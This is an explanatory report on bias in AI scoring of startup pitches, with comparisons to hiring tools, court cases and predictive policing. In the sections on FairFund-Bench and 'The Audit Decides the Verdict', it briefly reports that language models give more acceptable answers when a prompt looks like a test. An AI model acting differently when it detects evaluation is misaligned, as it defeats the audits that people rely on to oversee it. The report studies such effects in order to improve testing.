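Fundr scores startups and openly uses protected traits, adding weight for founders from underrepresented backgrounds. *Meet Fundr, the Startup That Wants to Use AI* (Tepper, 2020) reports that applicants answer 90 questions, ranging from the company's revenue to a personality test. Fundr's founder, Lauren Washington, had struggled to raise money even after her earlier company won $250,000 in a pitch competition. She wants the score eventually to replace introductions through mutual contacts, which would remove one likely proxy for gender and ethnicity. People helped choose Fundr's first 15 companies from about 450 applicants, and Washington expected to need at least five years to measure the effect.

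A small change in a score bonus can have a large effect near a cut-off. Suppose a fund in the 2,000-founder example keeps using the credential and adds a bonus to every woman's score. With a bonus of 0.10, women get 80 of the 200 places. With 0.11, strong women without the credential overtake strong men with it, and women get all 200. Real scores are more spread out, so the change would be less abrupt, but a fund would still need to test the shortlist with several bonus sizes.

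To run that test, the fund must know which founders are women. Datta and colleagues' method for finding proxies also needs data on the protected trait, and Kim notes that auditing a finished model for racial bias requires information about race. A fund that has deleted this information, or never collected it, must ask founders or guess from their names. Whether it may legally use that information to repair the model is a separate question. Sharma explains that guessing makes a strong proxy look weaker than it is, because uncertain guesses pull the estimated make-up of every group of founders towards the overall average.

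## Language models as judges of startup pitches

A fund without useful deal records can still score a startup by pasting its pitch into a language model and asking whether the company deserves a meeting. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues had a language-model agent screen 61,814 early-stage ventures from a venture capital database and found that the agent outperformed people.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of general text. This text includes news stories, forum posts and biographies of founders, but it isn't labelled with whether an investor should have backed anyone. They then train the model further to give useful and acceptable answers, which includes avoiding open prejudice. *Does AI perpetuate the boy’s club in startups?*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, mentions filtering out biased text and adding examples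 of women in leadership. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name or gender.

For a language model to inherit investors' bias, their past decisions must have shaped its training data. They do so only indirectly, for instance because journalists write more about founders who raised money. The model's inputs must also reveal the founders' gender or ethnicity, as a pitch deck with their names on it usually does.

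Any bias is also harder to trace. Nobody can retrain ChatGPT on a history in which investors ignored gender, so researchers change the founder's name on a pitch and compare the answers. This shows whether the model reacts to the name, but the reaction could come from investors' decisions, from stereotypes in unrelated text, or from the developers' attempts to remove bias.

### 26,000 evaluations of identical pitches

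Botelho and colleagues asked GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to evaluate startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name, which they varied to suggest different genders and races. Their paper, *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, was on a conference programme in August 2026. Gornall and Strebulaev had run a very similar test on human investors.

Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented groups. It ranked them last less often than other founders, but they were no more likely to win.

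Suppose a model ranks ten equally good pitches, so that each has a 10% chance of landing in each place. Now suppose that whenever a certain founder would have come tenth, the model puts her ninth instead. Her average place improves from 5.5 to 5.4, but her chance of coming in the top two is still 20%. A fund that reads only the top two pitches would be no more likely to read hers, although a study of average ranks would show a small advantage.

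A single result for all underrepresented founders can also hide differences between groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men in tests on résumés.

### A second opinion on a biased comment

Botelho and colleagues then ran "Second Opinion" experiments, in which GPT evaluated each pitch alongside a comment that imitated a biased human evaluator. Some comments were openly about the founder's identity, and might doubt that a woman can run an engineering company. Others presented the bias as neutral business criticism, and might say that her market is too small.

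GPT corrected the open bias more readily than the disguised bias. Its corrections were limited, which implies that the biased evaluator's opinion still influenced GPT's assessment.

Bias can enter through the meeting transcripts a language model reads, regardless of its training data. At the funds that Hellmann and colleagues studied, language models already read call transcripts and draft parts of investment memos. Kanze, Huang and colleagues found that investors mostly asked men about potential gains and women about avoiding losses. A transcript of a woman's meeting may therefore contain many answers about risk and few about growth. A model that summarises it accurately will produce a weaker case for her company without mentioning gender, and the transcript will contain no prejudiced remark for the model to correct.

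### Two readings of the GPT results

Botelho and colleagues call the pattern symbolic compliance. In their view, language models suppress overt discrimination without changing how they evaluate pitches, so inequality persists. An earlier abstract of the study, which reported the same number of evaluations, was somewhat more favorable to GPT. It said GPT "even modestly supported" underrepresented founders, mainly by sparing them bad outcomes.

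The results also fit a judge that is mostly fair. The pitches were identical, so every founder should have had the same chance of winning, and extra wins for underrepresented founders would have been favouritism. These founders came last less often, which is unequal treatment in their favour.

The Second Opinion results fit this reading less well. An unbiased judge would ignore an insult completely, because it contains no information about the company, and would discount a complaint about market size less, because it may be correct. GPT also discounted insults more than complaints about market size, but its corrections were limited.

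A further test could attach the same business criticism to the same pitch under a White man's name and a Black woman's name. If GPT lowered both scores equally, it would be passing on the colleague's opinion without adding its own bias. If it lowered hers more, the business language would be hiding a bias in the model. Either result would be a problem for the fund, because a partner's prejudice can lower a founder's score if the partner phrases it as a commercial concern.

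### ChatGPT as adviser and as investor

Li, Cao and colleagues looked for stereotypes about entrepreneurs' personalities rather than reactions to names. According to CUHK Business School, they first asked ChatGPT to describe successful entrepreneurs using a list of eight traits, including dominance, aggressiveness, warmth and sensitiveness. It consistently chose assertive, expressive and warm for both men and women.

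The researchers then gave ChatGPT texts that emphasised masculine traits, feminine traits, both or neither, and asked it to evaluate a proposal from a founder whose gender was not stated. It showed little sign of stereotyping. It also showed no bias against women when it judged real business ideas from Reddit, and it gave higher marks to ideas written in a warmer, more collaborative style.

The result changed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to act more like a venture capitalist by weighing personality traits and detailed business ideas to calculate an investment score. It then favoured assertive, risk-embracing pitches. Li argues that the formula makes the task look like mathematics, so the model does not associate it with gender.

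That explanation is plausible, but the model may also have followed the instruction. Text about venture capital is full of praise for bold founders, and a good imitation of an investor would include investors' tastes. The model would then have inherited those tastes from writing about investors rather than from their deal records. The test changed both the role and the scoring method, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

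A preference for assertive pitches puts women at a disadvantage only if they write less assertively than men on average, and it would equally hurt a man with a warm style. If women do write less assertively, style is a proxy for gender in the sense of the previous section, and it would remain in the pitch after the founder's name was deleted.

The test is still worrying for funds because asking for an investment score is much closer to how they use these models than asking what makes entrepreneurs succeed. However, the school's account omits the sample sizes and the version of ChatGPT the researchers used.

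A fund could have several language models evaluate pitches in different roles, then combine the results. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested different language models, roles and prompts on samples of 60 business models. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Similarly, Botelho argues in *How do AI-assisted human capital evaluations reshape opportunity?* that standard criteria can remove biases peculiar to individual evaluators. Neither method removes a bias that all the evaluators share, and a ranking that resembles the experts' may also reflect their stereotypes.

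### Predicting which founders succeed

Researchers have also tested whether language models can pick successful founders. For *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) collected 9,000 profiles of mostly American founders, 810 of them successful, from sources including LinkedIn and Crunchbase. They removed names, companies, places and dates so that models could not recognise the founders, but kept each founder's education, jobs and earlier exits.

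Chen and colleagues tested nine models on VCBench: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o had the best overall score. Of the founders it picked, 29.1% were successful, 3.2 times the rate in VCBench. Leading venture capital firms beat their own market average by a factor of 2.9. The comparison is rough because 9% of founders in VCBench succeeded, compared with only 1.9% in reality. Chen and colleagues warn that the multiples may not hold in real-world conditions.

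The paper reports no results by gender or ethnicity. Removing founders' names prevents a model from reacting to them directly, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the model finds successful women as often as successful men. Even if the founders' gender were known, some models find too few successful founders for a reliable comparison. GPT-5 found only 4.3% of them, or about 35 people. If a tenth of the successful founders were women and GPT-5 found them at the same rate as men, only three or four of those 35 would be women.

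The labels partly reflect investors' past choices. A founder counts as successful if the company went public or was sold for more than $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. The unsuccessful founders had all raised at least $100,000, so the data excludes people whom every investor refused. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025), which uses language models to turn founders' profiles into features for other models, applies the same thresholds to 10,825 founders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that underrepresented groups are more likely to be absent from their data or inconsistently recorded.

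Earlier exits also reflect investors' past choices, and they have the most influence on the predictions. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, found that 8.5% of VCBench founders with no earlier exit succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those with one and 60% of those with two. Simply picking every founder with an earlier exit worked almost as well as a model with 28 features, scoring 0.289 against 0.303 on a measure that gives more weight to how many picks succeed than to how many successful founders are found.

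Picking founders by their earlier exits is a narrow way to find talent, since 84% of the successful founders had never had one. Ihlamur could barely distinguish that 84% from the founders who failed. Ihlamur does not break down the results by gender or ethnicity.

### Language models tuned on deal records

Sadia and Cheng (2025), in *CrunchLLM*, went further and trained language models on Crunchbase records to predict whether a company had been sold or gone public. They compared small open models, including Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, TinyLlama and GPT-2. Without extra training, the models were right about 45% to 51% of the time, roughly what a coin toss would achieve on balanced data. CrunchLLM, their tuned model, reached 89%. (Their figures do not all fit together. They report an F1 score, which averages precision and recall, of 0.90, although both of those are below 0.84.)

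The original claim about inherited bias applies again once a language model is tuned. The model's inputs include the money a company has raised and its numbers of funding rounds and investors. These all depend on earlier investors' decisions, so the tuned model can pass on those investors' bias even if it never sees a founder's name.

Look-ahead bias probably also makes the 89% overstate how well the model would forecast. Sadia and Cheng used Crunchbase data from June 2025, when the successful companies had already had years to raise money and hire executives.

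CrunchLLM also generates a short justification for each prediction. Sadia and Cheng report that these justifications consistently cite funding, the number of investors and the size of the executive team. But they had trained the model on template-based justifications that cited factors such as strong funding and a large executive team for successful companies, so the model's justifications are poor evidence of how it reached its predictions. If a founder reads that "limited funding" is the reason for a low score, that commercial explanation may conceal an earlier investor's bias. Sadia and Cheng give no results by gender or ethnicity and leave fairness to future work.

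### How far results on older models carry over

The newest model in the original VCBench test, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since, but some of the findings apply to any version. Any model that learns to predict funding accurately will reproduce investors' penalties, and any model that reads only one pitch will struggle to tell a biased criticism from a fair one. A stronger model may do better if it can check the criticism, for example by looking up the market's size.

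Reactions to names are less likely to carry over from one version of a model to the next. They depend partly on how developers train the model to discourage prejudice, and that training can change with each release. A new version could favour a group that the old one marked down.

Even tests of the same model produce conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which measures bias in how language models allocate resources, attributes some of the conflict to test design. A model may show different biases when it judges applicants one at a time than when it compares several in one prompt. Models have also made positive statements about African Americans when asked openly, but very negative associations when only dialect signalled race. They also give more acceptable answers when a prompt looks like a test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that such effects of test design are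 comparable in size to demographic bias. In recruitment, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert could change how models scored women.

A fund learns little about its own system from a published result on ChatGPT. It would learn more by running real pitches through its own prompt with the founders' names swapped, counting who reaches the shortlist, and repeating the test whenever the model or prompt changes. To detect a preference for assertive writing, which swapping names would not reveal, the fund would have to rewrite the same pitch in different styles and compare the scores.

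## What hiring tools show

Hiring is the closest comparison to startup investing. Like investors, recruiters sort through many applications quickly, turn most of them down and rarely find out how the rejected applicants would have done. Their records can also be used to train a model. Researchers know more about hiring models than about investment models, partly because some employers have let them compare a model's choices with those of the company's recruiters.

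### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known failure is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. About a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

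By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills that nearly all applicants listed, and favoured verbs that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

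Engineers edited the models to ignore the terms they had found, but couldn't rule out that the models would sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The common explanation for the bias, that most of the résumés came from men, may not be enough. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and a company hires 10% of each. Marking down the word "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired, because women are hired at the same rate as men. Ceccon and colleagues likewise found that a shortage of women in the training data mattered far less than biased labels. If Amazon trained its models to predict hiring, the penalty suggests that women had been hired less often than men with similar résumés. If it trained them to find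 people who resembled past hires, the shortage of women alone could explain the penalty, because 90 of the 100 people hired in the example are men.

Dastin does not say what the models were trained to predict, so we can't tell from this case whether they inherited bias from recruiters' decisions. It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from getting a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. No one has published a comparison of the tool with the recruiters, who may have treated women better or worse than it did.

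### A model that beat the recruiters

Cowgill (2020) made that comparison in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Applicants who never got an interview counted as failures, so the label combined the decisions of recruiters and interviewers. Such a model could easily have copied the recruiters' bias.

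The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Cowgill randomly chose half of these to get an interview automatically, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

The most informative candidates are those whom the model approved and the recruiters would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. About 37% of them passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the code they added and deleted. (Lines of code are a crude measure, though colleagues reviewed each contribution.)

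According to Cowgill, the model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or work experience. There is less evidence for this than for the quality of the hires. The 2020 draft states the result in its introduction, but its sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise contain only headings.

A model that penalises a group, such as inexperienced applicants, can still get more of them interviews if it marks them down less than recruiters did. Amazon's hiring tool lowered a score for the word "women's", but this alone does not show that women would have done better with human recruiters.

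Cowgill also tested what happened when recruiters knew the model had approved a candidate. They agreed with it on 85% of the applications that were still active, compared with 60% when they judged independently. At a venture fund, a partner who sees a model's score before reading a pitch may check the model less effectively than the fund expects.

### When inconsistent decisions help

Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters' inconsistency creates accidental experiments. When a recruiter usually rejects a certain kind of applicant but sometimes lets one through, the exceptions provide data on how such applicants perform.

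Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between an applicant from a famous college, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and one from an obscure college, who has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers the famous college but is inconsistent, and picks the stronger applicant 40% of the time. Since the records count anyone without an interview as a failure, the success rates are:

obscure college: 0.40 × 60% = 24%

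famous college: 0.60 × 30% = 18%

A model trained on these records will always pick the stronger applicant. If the recruiter had picked that applicant only 25% of the time, the rates would be 15% and 22.5%, and the model would always pick the weaker one, doing worse than the recruiter.

In general, the model corrects the bias only if:

q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Here q is how often recruiters pick the stronger type of applicant, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the stronger and weaker types will pass. The greater the difference in ability, the less inconsistency the model needs. Even when the model chooses correctly, it underestimates the difference. In the first example, the stronger applicant is twice as likely to succeed as the weaker one, but the model rates them only a third more likely.

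If women and men are equally good, p₁ and p₀ cancel out, and the condition requires q to be more than one half. Recruiters who favour men never meet the condition, so a model trained this way will reproduce their preference, however inconsistent they are. The mechanism can correct bias against a group only if its members are better than the people recruiters prefer. Cowgill also suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about college grades for a model to correct their errors, but too consistently biased about race or gender for it to do so.

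Biased interviewers create another limit. If they mark down the people recruiters let through, the recorded results are wrong too. Beyond a certain point, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will correct the errors.

Much of the difficulty comes from counting applicants who weren't interviewed as failures. A developer who trains only on interviewed applicants would see pass rates of 60% and 30%, whatever the recruiter's preference. But recruiters may have interviewed so few applicants of one type that the model has little data on them.

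### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a way to gather that evidence. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

Li and colleagues trained two models on applicants whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The standard model ranked new applicants by their predicted chance of getting hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

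score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another has 10% with 5 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which brings their scores to about 16% and 20%, so it ranks the second higher. It then learns from the result, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

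They applied both models to applications from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many people as the recruiters had actually interviewed.

| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. By the company's own criteria, the standard model chose far better candidates than the recruiters did, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic people by more than half. It also raised the share of women, so a fund that checks its model only for gender bias could miss a serious ethnic gap.

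The quality of the exploring model's choices was slightly lower than the standard model's, at least at first, but it chose almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants. Their share should have fallen over the 16 months if those chosen had kept doing badly, but it did not. Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the standard model's choices match the ethnic mix of the applicants. This reduced the estimated share hired to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' result. They think the quota was too rigid because it required a fixed mix in every batch of 100 applicants, even when the strength of the candidates varied.

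The exploring model still improved on the recruiters without data on race or gender. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its choices, a smaller share than before but still larger than the recruiters' share, and the quality of its choices fell slightly. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. Without data showing that they belonged to the largest group of applicants, their education and work histories made them look more unusual to the model.

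These results come from old records, not from a company that used the models. Li and colleagues had to use the results of applicants who were interviewed to estimate how similar applicants who weren't would have done. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters probably hadn't spotted such weaknesses.

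A bigger limitation is that the study measures applicants' quality by whether the company chose to hire them and they accepted. If interviewers were biased against Black applicants, the standard model would have learned that bias. Li and colleagues found some signs that higher scores from either model also went with better performance at work, but they had performance data on only a few hundred people.

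### Audits of language models on résumés

Amazon's tool and the models in these two studies learned from employers' own records. A language model such as ChatGPT can score résumés without such training, so researchers test it for bias by changing the name on a résumé.

Some tests found a strong preference for White men. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* describes one in which models preferred male-sounding names nearly 90% of the time but never preferred Black men. Several later audits found bias against men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises an evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. In another audit, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

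Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same test, based on an experiment with human employers. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name, and decided whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so it called White applicants more often, by 2.12 percentage points. In the original experiment, with large American companies, the gap was 1.6 points.

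None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of these results might be due to chance, given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while most of the others favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

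Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove prejudice first overcorrected the models and later made them more neutral. This is plausible, but the trend over time is less certain than it looks, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023 and models from the same family can differ greatly. A small Llama model from July 2024 had the largest preference for Black names, while a larger one released four months later had almost none.

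Results also differ between models given the same test in the same year. In *FAIRE* (2025), where 1 is the best rank, GPT-4o gave women an average rank of 1.15 and men 1.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave women 1.89 and men 1.11. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports many effects of exactly zero and others in both directions.

Results also depend on the test's format and wording, as they do for startup pitches. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical decisions about applicants with different names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. When a model ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an advantage at least comparable to any ethnic group's. A fund that asks a model to rank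 several pitches should therefore shuffle their order.

The models ranked all the applicants equally when their résumés differed only in name. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. But the models usually recognised these comparisons as tests of fairness, so the results are a poor guide to how the models behave in real hiring. Researchers can also make a model look biased by accident. In one part of the audit, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, because the Black and White names were attached to different applications. With that corrected, the effect was 0.01 points.

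These audits provide little evidence that today's language models generally penalise women or Black applicants because of their names. They also don't show how a model trained on a fund's own deals would behave.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen job applications. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the company, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He claims that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

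Workday was not the employer for those jobs, so the case depends partly on whether a vendor can be liable. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly given Workday's software part of their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

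In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs are now asking to sue on behalf of much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

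Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked the court to break up the age group as well. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three different features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer switches on and configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. The hearing is on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

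Workday's defence shows how hard it can be for applicants to prove what happened to them. They need to show that the software scored or screened them, but the vendor and the employers hold that information. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin in 2018 that applicants might never know an employer had used such a tool. A founder who gets no reply from a fund may likewise never know whether the fund used one.

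### How far the comparison applies to investing

Li and colleagues list investing among the selection problems their approach could apply to. The main obstacle is the small number of investments. Their hiring models learned from 2,617 interviews over two years, while Jang and Kaplan's Chicago fund made only 114 investments in more than six years. If women led 15 of those companies and one succeeded, the fund could hardly tell whether the true success rate for companies led by women was 5% or 15%. The chance of getting exactly one success in 15 is 37% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one.

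A fund could also explore through meetings, which cost less than investments. A firm that meets about 50 companies a year could reserve five of those meetings for founders whose predicted outcomes were most uncertain. But a meeting's immediate result is a partner's opinion, so a model trained on it would predict which unfamiliar founders impress partners rather than which ones succeed.

Investors may be inconsistent enough for Cowgill's argument to work in some cases, since other investors later backed many of the companies that the Chicago fund had passed over. Cowgill notes that differences between recruiters can be as useful as inconsistency in a single recruiter. But Cowgill (2019) warns in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent. If most investors share a stereotype, their decisions would provide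 few of the accidental experiments that the argument needs.

Results also arrive much faster in hiring than in startup investing. An employer knows within weeks or months whether an applicant passed the interviews, and Li and colleagues updated their models after every 100 applicants. Startups can take many years to succeed or fail. By the time a fund learns whether an unusual investment worked, the market may have changed.

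It is also harder for a fund to judge the quality of the extra companies it backs, because its money can help them succeed. Cowgill could give extra applicants an interview and see how good they already were, because an interview doesn't make someone a better programmer.

The exploring model's bonus for "upside potential" measures how uncertain its estimate is for a type of applicant, not the chance that one of them will be a huge success. In venture capital, a fund could be fairly certain that a type of company usually fails and occasionally makes a fortune. The model would give such companies little bonus, so a fund that cares about returns would need to train it on a label that reflects the rare fortunes.

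Employers and investors also have different legal duties. Federal rules require American employers to keep job applications for at least a year, which gives an applicant who sues some chance of finding out what happened. In Connecticut, Mills reports, a law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Because founders seeking investment aren't job applicants, rules for employers don't require a fund to keep the pitches it refused or the scores its model gave them. The company Li and colleagues studied also asked applicants for their race and gender, so the researchers could compare all applicants with those each model chose. Cook and colleagues had no such records for startup founders.

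## What predictive policing shows

When a model stays in use, its decisions eventually shape the data it is trained on, creating a feedback loop. If a fund screens startups with a model this year, next year's training data will include a lot about the companies the model picked and little about those it rejected. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where a program forecasts crime from police records and officers act on the forecast.

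### What a crime forecast learns from

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) distinguishes place-based systems, which forecast where and when crime may occur, from person-based ones, which forecast who will commit or suffer it. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed the best-known place-based program, PredPol, which the company renamed Geolitica in 2021. It gives officers a map of 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol during a shift.

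PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its forecast for an area at time *t* is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. The program uses the type, place and time of past crimes but no information about anyone's race.

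Burglary victims usually call the police, but officers have to discover most drug possession themselves. The number of recorded drug crimes in a district therefore depends on how many officers go there as well as on how many people use drugs. Calls from the public are also an uneven measure, because people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. Police can also distort the figures. Richardson and colleagues describe commanders in New York who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints.

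### Drug records in Oakland

To measure the bias in police records, researchers need an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, made one for drug use in Oakland, California. They built a simulated population that matched the city's census figures and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

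Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but in 2010 police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac write that such a program "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

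Biased records alone can produce that result, without any feedback. For a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the program sends them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur, but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

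Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG)'s *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The loop also doesn't depend on the survey, because extra patrols would make even a perfectly representative record unrepresentative.

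Another objection was that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, but some police departments used it to do so against the company's advice. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and its colour determines which district the only officer goes to. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn; otherwise the urn stays as it was.

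Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, but police used to visit A more often. The record starts at 60 crimes to 40. If the next 1,000 patrols follow that split, the average result is:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Recorded crimes afterwards | 120 | 80 |

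The gap has doubled from 20 crimes to 40, and A still gets 60% of the patrols. An analyst who checked the forecast against the new records would find it accurate.

The split varies by chance at first but eventually settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting record. If district A starts with 60 recorded crimes and the other with 40, A's final share will very probably be between 50% and 70%. If each starts with one recorded crime, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so a few chance discoveries early on can permanently send most patrols to one of two identical districts. An officer who chose between them by coin toss each day would learn that they were the same.

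The result is more extreme when the districts' crime rates differ. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B eventually gets every patrol, even if A had far more recorded crime at the start. The loop therefore preserves an old bias when the rates are equal and exaggerates a real difference when they are not.

B can take a very long time to dominate the record when the two rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal starting records, A's recorded crimes would typically have to multiply about 3.5 billion times before B had 90% of the record. B gets there faster if the rates differ more or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let old records gradually drop out. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the first area,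 but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there.

Their correction discards a share of the crimes that officers find in each district, in proportion to how often officers visit. In the example, A gets 60% of patrols, so the department ignores 60% of the 60 crimes found there and keeps 24. It ignores 40% of the 40 found in B and also keeps 24, so the two districts now add equally to the record.

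Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because they are recorded wherever the officer is. These reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The correction also assumes that officers' discoveries and residents' reports both match the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they don't.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

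The best experiment on real patrols found almost no difference in the minority share of arrests between days when officers used an algorithm's maps and days when they used a human analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 boxes from either the algorithm or the analyst, and they didn't know which. Black and Latino people made up 86.2% of the arrests in the comparison on the analysts' days and 86.6% on the algorithm's.

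Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did recorded crime there, and police made no more arrests per crime. The Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 49% on the analysts' days and 56% on the algorithm's. That difference is not statistically significant, but there were only 169 arrests on the analysts' days, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

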